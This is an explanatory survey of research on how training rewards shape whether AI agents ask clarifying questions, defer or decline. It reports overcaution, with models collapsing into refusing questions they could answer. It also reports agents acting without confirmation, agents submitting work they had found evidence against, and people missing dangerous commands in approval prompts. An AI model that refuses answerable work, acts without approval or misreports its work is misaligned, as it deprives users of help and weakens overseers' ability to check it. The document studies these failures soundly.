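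"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks score uncertainty. Nine grade pass-or-fail and give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to check software repairs. The paper mainly criticizes benchmarks, which affect training because developers want high scores on them. A reward for finished tasks scores agents the same way, so it builds the incentive to guess directly into training.

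Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

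This is the same kind of threshold as in the deferral rule, where an agent should hand over a decision when p < 1 − c/w. Setting t to 1 − c/w makes the penalty for an error w/c − 1. For the permanent deletion, where c = 5 and w = 100, a wrong action should therefore lose 19 points. With a backup, w is 10 and the penalty falls to 1 point.

Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the instructions because a model can't otherwise determine how cautious to be, and no single level of caution is best for every unstated penalty. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, but think that harm varies too much between uses and users for this to be practical. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets, so long as the instructions state them. Their argument is theoretical and concerns when to withhold an answer. Since every abstention scores 0, a model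 scores no better for asking a useful question than for saying "I don't know".

### When a question can still pay

Pass-or-fail grading doesn't discourage questions if the agent can get an answer and continue the task. It has no penalty for asking, so any question that raises the chance of passing is worth asking.

Asking for missing information can greatly increase the number of tasks an agent completes. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested a coding agent on 250 software issues with information missing. The agent solved 22.4% of them without clarification and 41.6% when it had the complete issue. It solved 36.8% when a separate model, trained to ask questions, asked an average of three questions to a simulated user who answered from the complete issue. If a developer trained an agent in that setting and rewarded it for completing tasks, attempts that asked good questions would score higher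 than attempts that guessed.

Pass-or-fail grading alone therefore doesn't explain why agents avoid asking questions. Something in training must also make questions useless, most likely the lack of a user to answer them or instructions that leave nothing to clarify.

### Nobody there to reply

In a common set-up, an attempt ends when the model writes a message without calling a tool. If that message is a question and no user is there to answer, the software treats the attempt as finished, checks the incomplete work and records a score of 0.

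Under GRPO, that 0 can make the model less likely to ask. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the practice version of the records task. In two it asks what "old" means, gets no reply and scores 0. In the other six it guesses, and two of the guesses are right. Two passes in eight give the same advantages as before, +1.73 for each correct guess and −0.58 for every other attempt, including the two that asked. The six guesses therefore average about +0.19. The update makes asking less likely and guessing, on the whole, more likely, even though two thirds of the guesses failed.

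If a user replies and both of the attempts that ask go on to pass, the same reward has the opposite effect:

| | Each attempt that asks | Each correct guess | Each wrong guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.19 |
| A user replies | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With nobody to reply, a single correct guess is enough for training to discourage asking. If only one of the six guesses passes, each question gets an advantage of about −0.38 and the guesses average +0.13. If none passes, the model learns nothing, so it isn't trained to ask on tasks where guessing is hopeless, even though those are the tasks where it most needs to ask. After enough updates, the eight attempts may no longer include any questions. Adding a simulated user at that stage would do little at first, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples.

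The way training tasks are selected may make this worse. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that practitioners routinely discard tasks that a model always passes or never passes, because such tasks provide no signal for reinforcement learning. A task that needs an answer from a person has a pass rate of zero when nobody replies, so this filter would discard it along with the broken tasks. It would keep a task with missing information that the agent sometimes guesses correctly. This could plausibly teach agents to guess silently, but that is an inference from how the filter works, and *Ignorance or Incompetence?* did not test it.

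Some agent training does include a simulated user, but usually an unrealistically helpful one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Every User Says It All* that developers train and test tool-using agents almost exclusively with simulated users who state every detail clearly. To study the effect, the researchers trained small models (Qwen3.5, with 2 and 4 billion parameters) with GRPO on retail customer service and travel bookings. They then made the simulated user harder to understand by giving each sentence in its replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]".

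On the retail tasks, the larger model succeeded 53.9% of the time after training with a clear user. Its success rate fell to 41.2% under the heaviest masking. A version trained with the masked user from the start did no better, succeeding 39.2% of the time under the same conditions.

The agent was not generally reluctant to ask. When the masking removed an identifier that the user had given on a retail task, the trained agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. On the booking tasks, one prompt made the agent ask five times as often after a masked reply, but its success was almost unchanged. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent had trouble working out which requirement was still open. GRPO did little to help the agent with this, because the method credits every step of an attempt equally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes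 a similar point about medical agents and adds that, if each question is also penalised, a reward for the outcome alone can favour deciding after one question.

A completion reward can thus preserve clarification requests when a user replies and the agent can't proceed without the answer, as when it needs an order number to look up an order. It doesn't preserve approval requests in the same way, because the agent can cancel an order without the user's approval. Bao and colleagues mention in their ethics statement that their agents acted without confirmation after training, and they acknowledge that their rewards did not account for whether an agent confirmed before acting.

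### Nothing missing from the task

When instructions are complete, asking a question can't raise the agent's chance of passing, so a completion reward gives it no reason to ask. Every attempt that stops because information seems to be missing scores 0, while some attempts that continue score 1. Over thousands of such tasks, a model could learn more broadly to treat its doubts as false alarms.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with mathematics. They trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, all of them solvable. Every problem carried an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the models gave that reply less often after training. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of "I don't know" replies fell from 30% to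 8%, and the other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

Next, they replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance with a necessary condition removed, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two of the other models reached about 80%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 4%. It learned to decline consistently only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

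This is the best evidence that solvable tasks are a cause, since the models and the training method stayed the same. But the experiment changed both the problems and what earned a reward on them. These changes are hard to separate, because a grader that rewards only correct solutions would score every attempt at an unanswerable problem 0, and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

The models also became less accurate on problems they could solve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The training carried over to factual questions without known answers, where the same model's refusals rose from 9% to 99%. But Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the model may have become too ready to refuse factual questions in general.

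Some models trained to abstain also decline questions they could answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, declined 89.7% of the questions it should have declined, up from 57.0% before its abstention training. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every model without this training attempted at least 78.7%. Before the training, it had correctly answered about half of the questions it later wrongly declined.

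All these experiments measure abstention. Saying "I don't know" ends the exchange, while asking for clarification brings back information that the agent then has to use. A model trained to ignore signs of missing information will probably also ask fewer questions, but these results don't demonstrate it.

### Training for reasoning

Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are trained heavily on problems with checkable solutions. If this training teaches models to suppress doubt, reasoning models should be worse at abstaining than ordinary models.

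In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of their extra training.

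Both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a completion reward. Tülu 3, an open family of models, allows a closer test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences. It declined after the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers in mathematics and instruction-following.

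The exception matters most for agents because it involves questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, which most resemble incomplete instructions. On these questions, the model began abstaining much less often while it was still learning from example replies, before any reward for completing tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few prompts with missing details. If so, the choice of training tasks caused the drop, and a developer could cause the same problem without any reinforcement learning.

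More thinking time didn't solve the problem. As one reasoning model's limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more answers right, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The models' reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final replies, so they hadn't simply overlooked the gaps, but they still gave definite answers. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did something similar on HiL-Bench, submitting work that it had already found evidence against.

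A more recent paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the main result. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven mostly by four of the six families, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed. On unanswerable tasks, these models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning.

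The two studies agree less well with a third on whether larger models abstain better. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference between ordinary Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better than smaller ones. Both results may be right, since one comparison used ordinary models and the other used reasoning models.

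Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning models better at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO to train four small models on a set of tasks, about 60% of which were unanswerable. They tried three rewards, two of which discouraged long reasoning in different ways. All three improved abstention. The simplest scored only whether the final reply was right, counting a justified abstention as right, and with it accuracy on answerable tasks fell by only about two points. So training for reasoning doesn't have to make models overconfident if it includes unanswerable tasks and gives credit for recognising them.

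That result comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. Leading companies may already train on such mixtures, which could partly explain the rise in HiL-Bench scores since April.

### Preferences for one reply at a time

Human feedback could discourage questions even without a completion reward. When a rater compares an answer with a clarifying question, the answer looks complete, and if it happens to assume what the rater had in mind, nothing seems wrong with it. The benefit of the question would appear only in the next reply, which the rater never sees.

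Two studies from before 2025 provide most of the evidence that rewards for finished tasks teach agents not to ask. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) changed what the preference labels measure. For each request, they simulated several users who wanted different answers. For example, people asking about "football" may mean different sports. If the model asked a question, each user replied and then received an answer. The score for a question or a direct answer was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer won ties.

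Three small models first learned to choose between asking and answering, then received further training on the outcome-based labels. F1 here measures how closely the answers users received matched the answers they wanted.

| Model | Asked before | Asked after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

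All three models asked more and gave better answers, so labels that take the next turn into account can make a model ask more often. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the same models on single-reply preferences, so they didn't show that ordinary labels make a model ask less. Their comparison with ordinary labels used models that always asked, and tested only which questions the models learned to prefer. Outcome-based labels gave an F1 of 32.8 to 36.5, depending on the model, and a reward model built from single-reply preferences gave 28.3 to 30.9. This shows that single-reply preferences are a poor guide to which question is useful. The researchers describe as speculation their claim that these preferences also explain why models seldom ask.

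Llama 2 asked more questions after training, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choice between asking and answering agreed with human judgements of whether the request was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often but at random.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) directly examined what happens during preference training. They took emotional support conversations and had models write the supporter's next message at each point. They then compared where the models and the human supporters asked for clarification, asked follow-up questions or acknowledged what the other person had said.

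To find the cause, researchers trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages, saving ten copies during each. They first trained it on example replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The first stage had no consistent effect on how well the model agreed with people about when to ask for clarification. During DPO, agreement fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement. This may be because only 13.77% of preferred replies in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones.

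Mistral's agreement with people got worse after preference training, but the model did not clearly ask for clarification less often. Such requests made up 0.47% of its messages before training and 0.93% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The preference labels were also synthetic, so they are not direct evidence about human raters. In other models that Shaikh and colleagues examined, which had learned from human preferences, the combined rate of clarification, follow-up questions and acknowledgements fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO. Even so, a reply that contains a question may lose a preference comparison for some other reason, such as being vague.

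Some later work assumes this link without testing it. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) calls it likely that current preference training inhibits questions, citing Shaikh and colleagues. The 2025 Tülu results partly conflict with that view, since abstention improved during preference training for most kinds of question. Both findings could be true, because a rater can see at once that "nobody knows" is a better reply than an invented fact, but the value of "which customers do you mean?" depends on the rest of the conversation, which hasn't happened yet.

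## How free questions and penalties for errors produce too much asking

Training can also make an agent ask for help too often. If questions carry no penalty and somebody always replies, an agent gains from asking whenever the answer might help even slightly. If wrong answers lose points and declining to answer doesn't, declining can become the safest choice, and some models trained this way decline questions they could answer correctly. The evidence on unpenalized questions comes from agents that consult a simulated user, but the evidence on error penalties comes from models answering trivia, so it applies only partly to asking for help.

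### When questions are free

Under the clarification rule, a question is worth asking when p₁ − p₀ > λ. If λ is zero, any gain is enough. Even an agent that is 99% sure what "old" means should ask, because the answer raises its chance of passing from 0.99 to 1.

A completion reward doesn't discourage useless questions either. Suppose two attempts at the records task both pass, but the agent asks ten questions about the format of the log file in one of them. Both score 1, so GRPO reinforces the attempt with ten questions as much as the other.

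*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested existing models on building block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a detail. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. In a pilot where questions were free, the models asked on almost every trial with a missing detail. The researchers couldn't tell real uncertainty from a habit of always asking, so they deducted 5 points for each question. Because a correct structure scored 20 points more than a wrong one, asking then raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points.

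When questions are free, the agent can also learn to ask people for things it could look up itself. The company's retention policy may be somewhere in its files, but finding it could take a dozen searches. Asking the records manager takes one tool call, and a simulated manager always knows the answer. If searching sometimes fails, attempts that ask will score higher on average than attempts that search.

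Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculated how a fee for sending a question changes the choice between searching and asking. In one of their examples, the missing fact has a 60% chance of being in the records, and if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, while each period of delay and each answer from the person cost 1. The person is available half the time. If the fee is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. At a fee of 3, it should search once before asking. It should search three times at 8 and six times at 60, after which another search has only about a 1% chance of success.

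Wang and colleagues also show that an agent should sometimes ask sooner if it has other work to do than if it has none, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

More questions don't necessarily bring more useful information. Bao and colleagues masked parts of a simulated user's replies and compared ways for their agent to recover what it had missed. Asking every time something was masked recovered 12% of the benefit of restoring the lost reply, while a single request at the right point recovered 41%.

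### Training with and without a price on effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained one model under several rewards, some of which penalised burdensome questions. They call their full method PPP, for productive, proactive and personalised.

The experiments used two kinds of task. In the coding task, the agent reads a bug report and finds the functions that need changing. In the research task, it searches a collection of documents to answer a difficult question. A language model rewrote the instructions to make them vague, which cut the average bug report from 194 words to 11 and the average research question from 97 to 18. One original question gave the history of a child who had gone missing several times since 2014 and asked what colour shirt the child was last seen wearing in 2018. The vague version kept only the shirt and the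 year.

The agent could question a simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano, which had the full instructions. The simulated user also rated the effort that each question took:

| Rating | What the user has to do | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer straight from the full instructions | No penalty; +0.05 for the session if every question is easy |
| Medium | Think about it, then reply "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
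| Hard | Do extra work, such as reading code or documentation | −0.5 per question |

The agent received these amounts on top of its task score. A third part of the reward depended on whether it followed the user's stated preferences, such as asking one question at a time. In the clarification rule's terms, λ is zero for an easy question and 0.5 for a hard one, so a hard question is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than half the full mark.

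Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1 before calculating GRPO's advantages. An attempt that fails the task therefore scores 0 whether it asked one hard question or ten. The penalties affect the reward mainly for attempts that make some progress on the task.

The model was Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters. It had these scores on the vague tasks before and after 200 training steps:

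| Reward used in training | Coding: task score | Coding: interaction score | Research: task score | Research: interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 37.6 |
| Task, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 | 26.6 | 47.7 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.5 | 39.6 |

On the coding task, the three trained models had almost equal task scores, but the interaction score was about twice as high with the effort penalties as without them. A fourth version, which kept the effort penalties but dropped the preferences, had an even higher interaction score of 87.2. The effect was much smaller on the research task.

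Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent without the effort penalties asks poor questions instead of addressing the real gaps, and that this can hurt its work. The coding results provide little support for this, since the model trained only for task success had the highest task score.

The interaction score is the share of sessions that put little burden on the user, not how often the agent asks. A session fails if one question is medium or hard. It also fails if the agent asks nothing and gets a vague task wrong, because the user would have to find and fix the mistake. A score of 37.8 could therefore come from too many questions, too few, or a mix of both.

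The number of questions is better evidence of over-asking. In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues counted how many questions the agent asked and how many were good:

| Reward for questions | Questions asked | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

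The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but the agent also asked less than half as many good ones, even with the bonus. Sun and colleagues give no task scores for these runs, so it is hard to know whether losing the good questions mattered much.

In the main experiment, the fully trained agent asked 1.2 questions per session, up from 0.5, and most were easy. Medium questions became more common at first and then rarer, which suggests that the agent learned to ask before it learned which questions to ask. Without the effort penalties, medium and hard questions kept increasing. With the penalties, the agent's ask rate on vague tasks still rose, from 50% to 100% on coding and from 51% to 85% on research, and it stayed low when the instructions were precise.

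### What people thought of the trained agent

Thirty-three people with programming experience then used three agents to fix real bugs: the fully trained model, the same model before training, and GPT-5. The study covered 100 bugs with each agent, and participants began every session with a short message.

The trained model asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the untrained model and GPT-5. Participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of the trained model's sessions, and often said that the other agents asked too few. Their overall ratings averaged 3.75 for the trained model, 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained model solved 71% of the problems, the untrained model 70% and GPT-5 85%, so the trained model probably was rated higher than the untrained one because of how it interacted with people.

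Participants still complained that the agent asked too many questions and that some were too general or repeated. It sometimes got stuck in a loop when the user couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more questions that people found hard to answer than the other agents did, even though such questions had been very rare in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the effort a simulated user estimates and the effort a person experiences. A penalty for effort is therefore only as accurate as the ratings it is based on. Developers can set the penalty in several other ways. Rewards for gathering information also carry a risk, because an agent might earn them by asking broad questions that draw long replies. *InfoPO* (2026) tested for this possibility.

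### When wrong answers lose points

An agent can also become too cautious because errors carry a penalty. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend, a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. (Papers often write this penalty as λ, but it is a different quantity from the price of a question.) With a chance p of being right, answering pays only when

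p > k/(1 + k).

A penalty of 4.5, for example, puts the threshold at about 0.82. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1, 0 and −1 sets the threshold at 0.5.

If the penalty for an error is larger than the harm justifies, even a rational agent will decline to act too often. With the penalty of 19 that suits the permanent deletion, an agent should act only if it is at least 95% certain. If the same penalty still applies when there is a backup, an agent that is 90% certain will decline to act, although it should go ahead.

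Training can go well past the threshold, as Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found when they trained two small models on factual questions with GRPO. These are the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / declined / wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
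| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| +1 correct, 0 declined, −1 wrong | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |

The pass-or-fail reward eliminated every "I don't know", while the penalty made Qwen decline five of every six questions. Some of the correct answers lost under the penalty were presumably lucky guesses, which the penalty is meant to prevent. But in one set of runs, with 64 questions in each training batch, Llama quickly began abstaining on every question, and learning stopped because all attempts scored the same.

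Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups of attempts that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which are common early in training. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two are refusals, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The size of the penalty doesn't change these numbers, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The model therefore learns to decline before it has learned which questions it can answer.

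Their remedy rewards declining only when no attempt in the group is correct, and mixes in the pass-or-fail reward early in training. After this training, Llama answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, declined 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong.

### How refusal can spread to questions a model can answer

It makes sense for a model to decline questions it usually gets wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can come to decline the others too.

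Suppose half the questions in a set are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5. Answering an easy question then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The model does best by answering only the easy questions. However, a model that starts by answering everything loses almost 1.5 points per question on average, and it can quickly reduce that loss by answering fewer questions of both kinds.

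The same parts of the network decide whether to answer every question, so an update that makes the model decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones. The hard questions have more influence on training because answering them loses more reward than answering the easy ones gains. If training could adjust the answer rate for each question separately, the model would learn to decline only the hard ones.

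Once the model rarely answers, further training does little to make it answer more often. The reward's effect on a, the model's probability of answering, contains the factor a(1 − a), which falls from about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time to 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the choice between answering and declining contains the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward's. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

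In their analysis, the collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- All questions depend on a shared, limited signal of confidence.
- Declining is an action the model can take during training.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents runaway refusal. If the penalty in the example is 1, answering every question earns 0.1 points on average, so the first condition fails. Che and colleagues think some projects that used rewards of +1, 0 and −1 may have reported no runaway refusal because their training questions were easy enough for this condition to fail.

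GRPO adds a further distortion when answers have become rare. If only one of eight attempts answers, its advantage is +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then favours answering anything the model is more than 50% likely to get right, even if the penalty was meant to set the threshold at 82%. So the same reward can make a model answer too rarely at one stage of training and too often at another.

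To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, with a first token that committed it to answering or refusing. They tracked 500 questions that the model could reliably answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from almost 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the probability stayed at 1. All three repetitions gave the same result.

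A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps, then partly recovered after more than 6,000. Its median probability of answering returned to 1, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model was still unlikely to answer many questions. This was a single run, and few developers would keep training for thousands of steps hoping for a recovery.

### Training confidence and choosing the threshold later

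The repair that Che and colleagues propose takes refusal out of training. The model must answer every question and also produce a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it. A model trained this way always produces a confidence value, so it can't get stuck staying silent.

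The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the first part of the reward, a model with a 30% chance of answering correctly would score 0.79 on average if it reported a confidence of 0.3, but it could score 1 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 2, trying to answer correctly and reporting 0.3 scores 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still scores 1.

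With this reward, the small model's coverage (the share of questions for which its confidence cleared the threshold) rose from 47% to around 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A small separate component read each model's confidence from its internal activity. The method has not been tested with models stating their confidence in words.

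Adjusting the reward is a poor way to control how often a model declines, which is another reason to keep the threshold outside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. These models did not collapse completely, and some still answered more than 90% of one set. Training only for accuracy and filtering by confidence afterwards gave an error rate 1.5 points lower on average with the same share of questions answered, and the developer could move the threshold at any time.

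### From declining to asking

None of these models could ask a person for help. An agent that asks can still earn the full reward afterward, which changes both how an error penalty works and how easily training can undo too much caution.

With a penalty of k for failure, raising the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ is worth (1 + k)(p₁ − p₀) points. Asking therefore pays when

p₁ − p₀ > λ/(1 + k).

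Raising the penalty for errors has the same effect as lowering the penalty for questions. With λ = 1 and k = 19, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points, which is the right threshold for the permanent deletion. For the deletion with a backup, the threshold should be 50 points, so an agent trained with the same reward would ask far too often, even without a collapse, because the penalty for errors is too large for the harm.

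An agent that has learned to ask about everything is also easier to correct than a model that always declines. Its attempts still succeed or fail, and if questions are penalised, an attempt that succeeds without asking scores higher than one that succeeds after asking. GRPO can then reinforce successes without questions, as long as the agent occasionally produces one. Without the penalty, both kinds of success score the same, so the reward doesn't encourage asking less.

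Deferral is most like declining to answer when nobody takes over in the training environment. If handing a decision to a person ends the attempt and always scores 0, it earns the same reward as "I don't know". An agent could plausibly learn to hand over everything under the conditions that Che and colleagues describe. Their experiments don't establish this, because they used short trivia questions, one family of models and a special token for refusing, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task has many ways to stop and many chances to change course.

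### What frequent questions do to people

A needless question takes somebody's time and may also hold up other work. In another example from Wang and colleagues, two agents are waiting for the same person, who is available half the time, and the second agent waits two extra periods on average. When the researchers had each agent decide as if it had the person to itself, the agents tended to ask too often and search too little.

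Frequent requests can also make people stop reading them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that ask for approval before running commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. These rates don't prove that people approve commands without reading them, because most commands are harmless and plans may need correcting more often.

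Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may also have taken less care than usual because mistakes in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. It doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect differences between testers who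 had long sessions and those who had short ones.

Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how much over-asking can reduce the value of a necessary request. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is about to permanently delete the wrong records, with w = 100 and c = 5 as before. A person who always caught the mistake would prevent an expected loss of 10, which justifies the interruption. A person who catches 17% of mistakes prevents an expected loss of only 1.7, and one who catches 5% prevents 0.5. Someone who clicks without reading spends less than 5 units of time, but the request then offers little protection.

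People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. According to the study, such users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, an approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports can't be used to measure how much automatic approval raises the risk, because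 they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Frequent approval can also mislead a developer who treats it as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. But people who switch off prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often.

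This kind of fatigue may affect clarification requests less, because nobody can answer "Which customers count as old?" by clicking "yes". But a tired person can still pick the first option or reply "whatever you think is best". An agent trained on a simulated user who always answers carefully would have no practice with such replies.

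## Setting a price, a budget or an error limit for questions

A developer can regulate how often an agent asks questions by setting a price, a budget or an error limit. A price subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each question, so the number of questions depends on the tasks. A budget fixes the number of questions, regardless of how useful they are. An error limit sets how often the agent may be wrong, and the agent asks as often as it must to stay within the limit. In experiments, all three change how models behave, and some trained models can adjust to a new price given in the prompt. Much of the evidence comes from simulated users, and some comes from agents that consult another model or decline to answer.

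### A price on each question

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a small dialogue bot to answer questions about films. A simulated teacher put a question to the bot, which could ask one question back before answering. These were the rewards:

| | Bot asks first | Bot answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 1 − price | 1 |
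| Final answer wrong | −1 − price | −1 |

They tried prices from 0 to 2. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so asking raises the expected reward only if

2(p₁ − p₀) > price.

At a price of 2, no question can pay, because the chance of success can't rise by more than 1.

Some bots, the "good students", had every relevant fact and received questions without spelling mistakes. The "poor students" lacked some facts or received questions with misspelled words they had never seen. Poor students always asked for help when the price of asking was low, and asked less as it rose. Good students stopped asking at a lower price because an answer helped them less. As the bots asked less, the poor students' accuracy fell more than the good students'.

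Setting a price on questions is useful because nobody has to decide in advance which tasks deserve one. However, a low price still led to some over-asking. In one task, good students asked the teacher for the correct answer even though they already had all the facts.

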